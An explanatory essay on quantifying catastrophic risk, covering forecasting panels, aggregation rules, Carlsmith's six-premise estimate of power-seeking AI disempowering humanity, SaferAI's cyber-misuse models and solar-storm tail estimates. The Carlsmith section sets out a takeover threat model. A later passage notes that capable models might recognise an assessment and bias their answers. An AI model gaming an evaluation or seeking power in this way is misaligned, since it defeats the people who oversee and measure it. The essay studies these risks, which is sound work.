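Hannah could still record 10% as her own forecast, but that wouldn't improve her score. Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for knowing what other people think, so knowing the truth helps only to the extent that other people know it too.

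In the XPT, participants with higher reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of disaster. The five AI specialists in the top fifth by reciprocal score had a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, a quarter of the median for all AI specialists. If a high score indicates good judgement, the lower estimates deserve more weight. Hadshar reports some evidence that people with higher reciprocal scores make more accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether that extends to forecasts for 2100. She also notes that superforecasters beat specialists only at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, which would help them predict each other's answers even if they knew nothing about AI.

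The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare participants' accuracy over short, medium and long horizons in the coming decades. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions.

Predictions of other people's answers are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys, and one question asked panellists to predict how the panel would later answer. After readers complained that these predictions weren't ordinary probabilities, the institute corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*. The two can differ. A panellist might give rapid progress a 30% chance and expect the whole panel to agree afterwards on whether it happened. Her single most likely value for the share of panellists who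 say "rapid" would then be 0%.

### Turning five forecasts into one

Suppose five people give a catastrophe probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 30%. The mean is 8.3% and the median is 1%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, o = p/(1 − p), so 10% becomes 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. Multiply the n people's odds together, take the nth root, and turn the result back into a probability:

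O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and p = O/(1 + O)

For the five forecasts, O is 0.0189 and the combined probability is 1.9%. The same five people can therefore support a headline of 1%, 2% or 8%. The rules also respond differently when one person changes her answer:

| Change to one forecast | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 1% | 1.9% |
| Lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | 8.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
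| Middle rises from 1% to 5% | 9.1% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Highest rises from 30% to 90% | 20.3% | 1% | 3.4% |

As with the Delphi panel, the mean suits someone who thinks the five are equally likely to be right. It is also the only one of the three rules under which the combined forecasts for separate risks always add up to the combined forecast for their total. The XPT superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, disease and natural causes add up to 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause, asked separately, was 1%. Risks missing from the list may explain some of the difference, but medians don't have to add up even when the list is complete.

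The drawback of the mean is that one person can determine it when the event is rare. In the first stage of the XPT, one superforecaster put AI extinction by 2030 at 21.9%. In a group of 88, that answer adds 0.25 percentage points to the mean, about 2,500 times the group's final median of 0.0001%. It may have been a considered view, a protest or a typing error. The institute reports medians, which such an answer barely affects, but this is also true when the person giving it knows something the others don't.

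The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence best. Suppose all five people learn something that multiplies the odds of the catastrophe by ten. The combined figure rises from 1.9% to 15.9%, whether they update before or after combining their forecasts. With the mean, updating first gives 29.7% and combining first gives 47.6%, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

*Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää et al., 2014) found that a version of this rule beat the mean and the median on geopolitical questions. That version also moved the combined forecast further from 50%, on the assumption that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. This adjustment is risky for forecasts of catastrophes. Squaring the odds in the example would turn 1.9% into 0.04%, which would be unjustified if all five people had read the same few papers.

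The geometric mean of odds is also very sensitive to tiny probabilities, which people can't judge well. One sceptic in the follow-up study started with an estimate of one in a billion. In a group of 11, changing that estimate to one in a million would raise the group's mean by 87%. A single estimate of zero would make the mean zero, whatever the other ten people estimated.

The geopolitical results can't settle which rule is most accurate for events with a probability of 1% or less, because that would take thousands of resolved questions about such events. For estimating expected losses, the case for the mean is stronger, since it gives weight to a forecast that puts the chance of disaster at 30%. The median describes fairly well what a typical forecaster believes. When forecasters roughly agree, the choice makes little difference. For example, Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters with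 a strong record, combined five estimates of the probability of a major war, ranging from 20% to 40%, into a figure of 25%, which is also their ordinary mean.

Organisers can also give more weight to forecasters who have been accurate before, as the forecasting platform Metaculus does (Institute for Security and Technology, *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, 2024). However the forecasts are combined, a single figure doesn't show how much the forecasters disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

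### What panels and platforms estimate now

LEAP's ninth survey, conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Both groups of forecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives a rough probability of 31% by 2035. Respondents most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as causes.

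The 50-death threshold is much lower than the $100 billion one. At $10 million per life, 50 deaths equal $0.5 billion, or 1/200 as much. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack on the American grid would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cost $100 billion. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack so far. One plane crash caused by faulty AI could meet the death threshold, so the 62% is mostly a forecast of much smaller accidents.

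For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, LEAP asked for separate estimates depending on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

| Median expert, AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimates in the slow row are close to those the XPT's superforecasters gave in 2022 for 2050 and 2100, and those in the rapid row are close to its AI specialists' estimates. Changing the assumed speed of AI progress from slow to rapid therefore shifts the LEAP experts' estimates by most of the difference between the two XPT groups. But those groups' estimates stayed far apart even when both assumed that advanced AI would arrive by 2070, so speed may not have been their main disagreement.

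LEAP's experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and 30% if it is slow. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 35% probability that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred, in response to a question by Tamay in *Ragnarök Question Series*.

Forecasters on the platforms give smaller disasters much higher probabilities. In October 2025, Metaculus showed an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032, and a 40% chance for at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* explains that a malfunction means the AI behaves unexpectedly, so disasters that people order or cause through negligence don't count. Traders on the play-money market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* gave a 71% chance by the end of 2030.

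The 40% is hard to reconcile with LEAP's forecast. Any malfunction that kills 1,000 people also meets LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths, so it should be less probable than LEAP's event over the same period. But LEAP's experts gave their event only about 31% by 2035, three years after the Metaculus deadline. At least one of these figures is probably wrong. Only 36 people had forecast on the larger Metaculus question by December 2024, when the forecast stood at 25%, and a few newcomers may have been enough to move it.

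Questions about infrastructure need even closer reading. Metaculus users gave an 11% chance of a significant American blackout before 2028 from a cyberattack "targeting AI systems". The question covers attacks on AI, so an attack on the grid that hackers carried out with AI wouldn't necessarily count. In 2023, Metaculus users gave a 0.5% chance that an infrastructure disaster would cost over $1 billion and be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack by the end of 2024. No such disaster occurred. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) required both the use of AI and the state responsible to be identified within about six months. Investigators often take longer than that, so forecasts on such questions depend partly on how likely the culprit is to be identified in time.

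One panel estimated the risk of an epidemic with and without advances in AI. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median estimate of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity was a baseline probability of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. This rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% with safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders. At constant rates, the probabilities over the fifteen years 2026–2040 are 4%, 20% and 6%. The median respondent expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but they had already done so in a follow-up test.

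### AI systems as forecasters

Language models can now make forecasts by searching for news, listing arguments and averaging several attempts. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system that did this and had a Brier score of 0.179 on questions from forecasting platforms, worse than the human crowd's 0.149. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions whose answers aren't yet known, so models can't have seen the answers in training. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on it and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. From the trend in scores, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gives a 60% chance that AI will clearly outperform most trained human forecasters on geopolitical events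 by the end of November 2026.

Even a model that beat every superforecaster on such a benchmark might be badly wrong about catastrophes. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says f, her expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the second term depends on the forecast. If the true probability is 0.1% and a model forecasts 1%, that term is 0.009², or 0.000081. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was about 250 times as large. A model could overstate every rare risk tenfold without visibly changing its overall score.

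Asking many models doesn't solve this either, since they aren't independent of one another. Using them to check for contradictions is more promising. A model can generate forecasts for hundreds of versions of a question, with different thresholds and dates, in minutes. An organiser could then look for cases like the one above, where a deadlier event gets a higher probability than a milder one.

AI forecasters also have to reason about events that have no base rate. FutureSearch's *Before January 1, 2028, will a coordinated, large-scale shutdown…*, apparently written by an AI system, forecasts whether governments will cut off much of the internet because of a disaster caused by AI. The analysis breaks the event into steps. An AI would have to cause catastrophic damage worldwide, and several countries would then have to respond with a deliberate shutdown and name the AI as the reason. The accuracy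 of the estimate depends on the probabilities given to those steps and on the assumption that the same outcome couldn't happen any other way.

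## Building a probability from the steps of a scenario

Engineers were breaking disasters into steps decades before anyone did so for AI. They used probabilistic risk assessment, which computes the chance of an accident from the chances of the events that lead to it. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), the method became prominent during the Apollo space programme and spread to nuclear power and chemical manufacturing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of the method to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex system.

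Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They use another, called an event tree, to work forwards from a first mishap, the initiating event, to what could happen next.

### An event tree for a power cut

Imagine a hospital that loses mains power once every five years on average, or 0.2 times a year. Generator A fails to start in 2% of power cuts, and so does generator B, which is needed only if A fails. If both fail, the hospital sends for a mobile generator, which has a 10% chance of not arriving in time. The event tree has four branches:

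| After mains power fails | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 0.2 × 0.98 | 0.196 |
| A fails, B starts | 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.98 | 0.00392 |
| A and B fail, mobile generator arrives | 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.000072 |
| All three fail | 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.000008 |

On these numbers, the hospital goes dark once in 125,000 years. But the calculation assumes that the three failures are independent. The general rule is

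P(all three fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails) × P(mobile fails, given that A and B fail)

Suppose that floods cause 1% of the power cuts. Both generators are in the basement, and any flood that cuts the power also fills the basement and closes the roads. Each barrier still fails as often as before, because floods account for half of each basement generator's 2% failure rate and a tenth of the mobile generator's 10%. But all three now fail together in about 1% of power cuts, so the hospital loses all power about 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years, which is 250 times as often as in the table. The chance of at least one total power loss in 2026–2040 rises from 0.012% to 3%.

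The flood is a common cause, a single event that defeats several barriers. Once generator A has failed, the chance that B fails too is about 51%, not 2%, and once both have failed, the mobile generator fails 99% of the time. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the right answer. The barriers' separate failure records don't show this dependence, because they are the same with or without the shared basement.

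This method suits power grids fairly well. Engineers can diagram a grid's generators, lines, transformers and breakers, and combine their known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that AI is harder because nobody can split a modern AI system into parts with separate failure rates, and because the system may fail through a sequence of events that nobody included in the diagram. They compare such a system to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

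They propose estimating likelihood and severity in wide bands, often spanning a factor of ten, instead of as exact figures. For likelihood, they suggest multiplying the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Bands show uncertainty better than exact figures do, but the range widens when they are multiplied. If each of the three factors could lie anywhere in a tenfold range, their product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

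### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, applied the same arithmetic to an argument. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Each of his probabilities assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
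|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands the uses of power and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
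| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the total as about 5% and called it "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, but his note about the change includes no new figures for the premises.

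Small changes to the premises' probabilities can double the total. Someone who gives the first five premises 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, and leaves the sixth unchanged, gets 10.4%. Each of those five figures is within 12 percentage points of Carlsmith's, and few people could make a convincing case for one over the other. Someone who now considers the first premise certain and accepts Carlsmith's other five figures gets 7.9%.

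Long chains like this may bias the result downwards, most obviously because a catastrophe could happen by a route that isn't in the chain. For example, even if premise 3 is false and a safe system would be easy to build, a careless company could still deploy a dangerous one. Carlsmith's numbers give a 31% chance that the first two premises are true and the third is false. If the chance of catastrophe in that case were 3%, this route would add 0.9 percentage points to his estimate. Carlsmith makes a small allowance for routes he missed, but he deliberately covers only one kind of AI disaster, not others such as a war fought with AI weapons.

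People are also reluctant to give a premise a probability as high as 98%, even when they have little doubt about it. The number of steps then affects the answer, as the number of boxes does on a survey form. Someone with no opinion who writes 50% for each of six premises gets 1.6%. If she splits the same argument into twelve premises and again writes 50% for each, she gets 0.02%.

A third reason, which Carlsmith lists among the possible biases, is that it's difficult to imagine a world where the earlier premises are all true. By premise 5, AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, and a reader who simply asks "could AI take over?" overlooks two effects of that damage. It would be strong evidence that the systems are hard to control, which should raise the probability of the next step. It would also frighten governments into acting, which should lower it. Carlsmith notes that nuclear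 accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States.

Other errors bias the result upwards. Leaving a step out of an argument has the same effect as giving it a probability of 100%. Premise 5 depends on many things, including whether AI systems could get enough physical work done by paying, persuading or threatening people. A reader may accept 40% for the whole premise without considering this. Some stated premises also get little scrutiny, such as the first and last, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly. He gives the last one 95%, but some people think that advanced AI systems might create a good future without humans. Lowering that probability to 50% would reduce the total to 2.7%.

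Nobody has measured which of these biases is larger, so there is no basis for adjusting Carlsmith's figure by a fixed amount in either direction. A forecaster can at least estimate the total directly before multiplying, and look for the reason if the two answers are far apart. The chain is more useful for locating disagreements. A critic who accepts Carlsmith's other probabilities but gives premise 3 only 5% gets a total of 0.6%. She and Carlsmith then know that they disagree only about how hard it is to build safe systems, and can ignore the other five premises.

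### Nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks

Modellers have more evidence about cyber attacks than about AI takeovers, because cyber attacks already happen. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), published in December by a team led by the non-profit SaferAI, presents nine models of attacks in which criminals or states use AI. The attacks range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to the most capable states stealing secrets. In two of the models, skilled hackers sabotage infrastructure by getting into a facility's office network and moving from there to the systems that control its machinery.

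Each model multiplies four quantities:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(an attempt succeeds) × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 groups that each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success would cause $20 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of these four quantities by 30%, the annual damage would rise to about $57 million, because the quantities are multiplied together and 1.3⁴ is about 2.86.

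The probability that an attack succeeds is itself calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods, lists 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving around inside it and avoiding detection. The team picked the tactics that each attack needs and assumed that the attack fails if any one of them fails. It then estimated each tactic's probability of success, given that the previous one had succeeded. This condition matters because a hacker who has got through three defences is probably attacking a badly protected company, and so has a better than average chance of getting through the fourth.

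The team first estimated the damage without AI, using past cases, police and security agency data, and reports by security companies. It then asked how the estimates would change if attackers had an AI that could solve problems up to a certain difficulty on one of two tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 tasks based on real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The main results are for the best AI available in October 2025 and for a future AI that could solve even the hardest tasks.

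No data connect scores on such a test to the number of successful break-ins to company networks, so this step relies on judgement. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in two rounds under the IDEA protocol. The experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. That scenario alone has ten quantities and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make up to 50 estimates per round, each with a range and a written reason.

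For the other eight scenarios, the team used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. The model received a description of each expert and estimated each quantity once in each role. One human expert then checked all the answers for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. In each of many rounds, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per round keeps a pessimist's high numbers together. If the simulation mixed experts within a round, high and low guesses would tend to cancel out, and the final range would look too narrow.

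### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. The proportional increase was largest for fraudulent emails. The estimates rose again with the stronger, hypothetical AI. For attacks on large infrastructure, the simulated experts' stated reason was that current AI couldn't help much with sophisticated intrusions, but an AI able to solve the hardest test problems probably could. None of the four quantities was the main cause of the increase in every scenario.

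In the other two scenarios, espionage by top states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the damage. The simulated experts suggested that unreliable AI tools could mislead and slow down skilled hackers. This explanation is possible, but Murray and colleagues also found a flaw in how the simulated experts gave their ranges.

For quantities such as damage, the team calculated the mean from a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b:

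mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the estimate without AI has a lowest value of $0.1 million, a most likely value of $0.2 million and a highest value of $5 million, which gives a mean of about $0.98 million. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes no difference might repeat the first two values but give $0.5 million as the highest. This lowers the mean to $0.23 million, so AI appears to have cut the damage by three quarters. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way, especially where the original range had a long tail.

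Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their results show how well simulated experts can substitute for human ones. The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the humans' by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 97% too low. For total damage, the humans' estimate of the increase due to AI was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

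The humans may have been wrong. One gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The average damage based on the humans' estimates was also higher than three quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a few extreme draws had a large effect on it. Still, eight of the nine models depend on a method that gave much lower results than people did in the only scenario where the two could be compared.

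Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Among the limits they give are these:

- Attackers have full use of the AI, as if its safeguards didn't exist.
- Defenders don't respond with better protection or AI of their own.
- The only harm counted is money, even for attacks on infrastructure that could kill people.
- Public data are mostly about attacks that succeeded and that someone noticed.
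- New kinds of attack don't fit. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, the figure without AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any amount still gives zero.

The first two assumptions make the estimates too high and the last makes them too low, so the direction of the overall error is unclear.

### A condition that came true early

The cyber models estimate the risk at each level of AI ability but do not estimate when AI will reach that level. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of human-caused epidemics, covered in the previous section, has the same form. Its estimate was 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities.

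Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that models already had these abilities should have put the risk at 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.3%, or 0.42% a year. A follow-up test then showed that models could already match top virologists, years earlier than the median expert had forecast. If that test is enough to show that models have these abilities, the risk implied by the experts' figures rises to 1.5% a year, without any new information about terrorists, laboratories or viruses.

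But the surprise is also a reason to doubt the 1.5%. The experts had probably imagined a much more capable AI passing the test in the 2030s. If the test was easier than they thought, passing it is weaker evidence of what a model could do for someone with a real laboratory, and the risk may be lower. However, governments have had less time to introduce safeguards than the experts expected, which would raise the risk. A conditional estimate is most reliable when the condition is met in roughly the way the forecaster pictured, which didn't happen here. It would be sensible to ask the same experts again.

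A condition closer to the harm would reduce this problem. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who estimated how much the risk of a terrorist epidemic would grow if AI enabled 10 percentage points more science students to make a virus as complex as influenza. An experiment with students could show whether AI had this effect, and the result would depend less on how a test was designed.

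### The chance that the model itself is wrong

A calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to drop that assumption:

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Here X is the disaster, and "sound" and "flawed" describe the argument behind the estimate. Suppose a model gives a probability of one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. Then

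P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001099

or about eleven in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the possibility of a flaw. The table keeps the 1% and the one in a thousand, and changes only the model's estimate:

| Model's estimate | Probability including possible flaws |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 11 in a million |
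| 1 in a billion | 10 in a million |
| Impossible | 10 in a million |

Once a model's estimate is below about one in 100,000, lowering it further makes little difference to the overall probability, which also allows for mistakes in the model. A modeller who works for a year to get the estimate from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the overall probability by about a tenth, and would do better to use the year to look for mistakes.

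Some published estimates are far smaller than any plausible chance that the estimate itself is mistaken. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Mangano, speaking at Oxford, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the chance of a flaw in such an estimate were one in a million, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a million, the probability of disaster would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

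A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in leading journals get, and papers can be wrong without being retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Ord and colleagues suggest separately estimating the chances that the background theory is adequate, that the model applies it adequately and that the calculations are correct. If those chances are 99.9%, 99% and 99.5%, the argument has a 98.4% chance of being sound.

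The risk given a flawed argument is harder to estimate. The formula doesn't provide it, and in the example it determines nearly the whole answer. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be one in a million again. A reasonable starting point is the probability someone would have given before seeing the argument, but people disagree about that probability for AI extinction.

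Ord and colleagues argue that a mistake in an extremely low estimate is more likely to have made it too low than too high, because nearly every other value is higher. This doesn't apply to an estimate like Carlsmith's 5.1%. If his argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, the estimate falls to 3.9% if the risk given a flaw is 1%, and rises to 9.6% if that risk is 20%. The formula also changes a moderate estimate very little when the chance of a flaw is small. It matters much more for the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.0001% (one in a million) for human extinction from AI by 2030, which could also be flawed even though it came from judgement rather than calculation.

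A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are, and the estimate would fall from eleven in a million to 1.1 in a million. But if both rely on the same mistaken theory, the second adds almost nothing, just as the hospital's second generator was little use in a flooded basement.

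### What modellers say is missing

Jackson and colleagues list most of these difficulties, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts and their own later analysis. They write that most current AI risk models treat their quantities as independent, an assumption that is "rarely justified". A language model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so AI can defeat several defences at once, as the flood did. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) criticise published estimates of AI risk on similar grounds in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*.

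Adding the dependencies requires many more estimates. A model with five quantities has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. Many of the pairs have no data, so experts would have to guess how strongly the quantities are related, and those guesses could make the result less reliable than a simple model's. Jackson and colleagues therefore see a case for keeping models small. They also recommend building several with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. Even if two models' estimates of the damage from cyber attacks differ by a factor of five, the same safeguard might prevent the most damage in both.

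Existing models also describe a single point in time, and the AI that the cyber models treat as current is already a year old. Defenders fix weaknesses and attackers try something else, sometimes within a single attack. Modellers would have to add still more quantities to represent this, or they could keep the models simple and update them often. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording every assumption along with its evidence and revising the model when something changes, such as the release of a much stronger AI.

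Workshop participants thought many current methods might give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. That seems right for a total that leaves out whole kinds of attack. But the estimate for a single scenario can be too high, as it may be in the cyber models, which assume that nobody improves their defences. A regulator who treated every estimate from these methods as a minimum could be badly misled.

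One problem with simulated experts is that their estimates come from the same kind of system whose danger is in question. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might recognise an assessment and give biased answers. They want people to test the method against known outcomes and oversee its use, but not to ban it, because human experts are scarce and expensive.

The biggest gap is validation. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but nobody has records of AI catastrophes, which the risk models are meant to help prevent. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model instead. For example, an uplift study can check the estimate for a single step by comparing the results of novice hackers who are given an AI model with those of novices who aren't. To find out whether the steps are independent, researchers would have to let the same people attempt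 several in a row.

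## Estimating infrastructure failures from past events

Power grids have decades of records, so analysts can check estimates of blackout risk against real blackouts. But the records include few or no examples of the worst failures. If none has occurred, analysts can still use the length of the record to estimate how high the failure rate could plausibly be. They can also extrapolate from smaller failures.

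### What a clean record allows

Suppose a grid has run for n years without a total failure, and that the failure rate r has been constant. The chance of n clean years is then e^(−rn). Statisticians usually set the upper limit on r at the point where a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is

r = 3/n

After sixty years without a total failure, the rate could still be as high as 3/60, or 5% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one total failure in the next fifteen years would be 1 − e^(−0.05 × 15), or about 53%.

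The true rate is probably well below the limit, but a single estimate requires an assumption about how plausible each rate was before considering the record. If all rates were equally plausible, the chance of a failure in the next T years is T/(n + T), which is 15/75, or 20%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard assumption, puts more weight on low rates and gives 1 − √(n/(n + T)), or about 11%. Dividing zero failures by sixty years gives 0%, which is the least defensible of the three estimates.

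The UK register estimates the probability of a national power outage at below 5% over five years. Great Britain would need about 290 years without such an outage to establish that from its own record, so officials have to rely on engineering analysis and on records from other countries.

Pooling data from several countries gives a longer record. Twenty similar grids, each with sixty years without a failure, would lower the limit to 0.25% a year, or about 4% over fifteen years. However, the analyst has to choose the grids without looking at which ones have failed. Leaving out Spain and Portugal because they had a blackout in 2025 would make every other grid look safer than it is.

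For a new technology, the rule gives only a loose upper limit. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and nearly four years without an AI catastrophe are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.75 catastrophes a year.

### Reading the rare end of a curve

When the record contains many smaller events, an analyst can fit a curve to them and extend it to sizes nobody has seen. One common method is to keep only events above some threshold. If the threshold is high enough, the amount y by which events exceed it usually follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

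P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ determines how quickly larger events become rarer. If ξ is positive, the curve has a "fat tail" that behaves like a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a size x falls in proportion to 1/x^a. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ), which falls much faster. If ξ is negative, there is a maximum possible size.

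Solar storms show how much this matters. An eruption on the Sun can throw out magnetised gas that disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and drives electric currents through power lines. Scientists measure a storm's strength with the Dst index, which is the average change in the field's strength near the equator, in nanotesla (nT). The index is negative during a storm because the field weakens, but researchers often drop the minus sign.

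In *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic “Big One”*, Roodman (2017) counts about 65 storms per decade above 100 nT since the index began in 1957. The strongest, in March 1989, reached 589 nT and cut off power to six million people in Quebec. Researchers often put the Carrington event, a solar storm in 1859, at about 850 nT.

Here are two simple curves that both pass through 65 storms per decade above 100 nT and one storm in sixty years above 589 nT:

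| Storm strength | Exponential tail | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|
| Over 589 nT | Once in 60 years | Once in 60 years |
| Over 850 nT | 0.7% per decade | 4.7% per decade |
| Over 1,760 nT | 0.00001% per decade | 0.4% per decade |

The curves agree at both points taken from the record, but differ by a factor of seven at the strength of the Carrington event and by a factor of about 40,000 at twice that strength. A real fit uses every storm above the threshold, which helps to choose between the curves, but the record contains very few extreme storms.

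### Riley's 12% and its successors

In 2012, the space scientist Pete Riley estimated a 12% chance per decade of another solar storm at least as strong as the Carrington event, assuming that storm strength follows a power law. His estimate became the most widely cited, though most later estimates have been lower.

Riley returned to the question with Jeffrey Love, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, in *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (2017). They estimated the probability at 10.3% with a power law and 3.0% with a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail. They warned that these forecasts may be upper limits if the Sun is entering a quieter period.

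Roodman estimated 0.33% per decade in 2015, then raised this to 0.70% after correcting for a bias in standard statistical methods when samples are small. *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* (Moriña, Serra and colleagues, 2019) estimated 0.92% for the decade 2018–2027. A 2020 study by Sandra Chapman and colleagues, which used 14 solar cycles instead of the usual five, estimated 0.7% per year, according to EarthSky. This is about ten times Roodman's revised estimate.

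The last column of this table converts the estimates to fifteen years, assuming constant rates:

| Estimate | Per decade | 95% interval per decade | 2026–2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley, power law | 12% | – | 17% |
| Riley and Love, power law | 10.3% | 0.9–18.7% | 15% |
| Chapman and colleagues | 6.8% | – | 10% |
| Riley and Love, lognormal | 3.0% | 0.6–9.0% | 4.5% |
| Moriña and colleagues | 0.92% | 0.46–1.87% | 1.4% |
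| Roodman | 0.70% | 0–11.6% | 1.0% |

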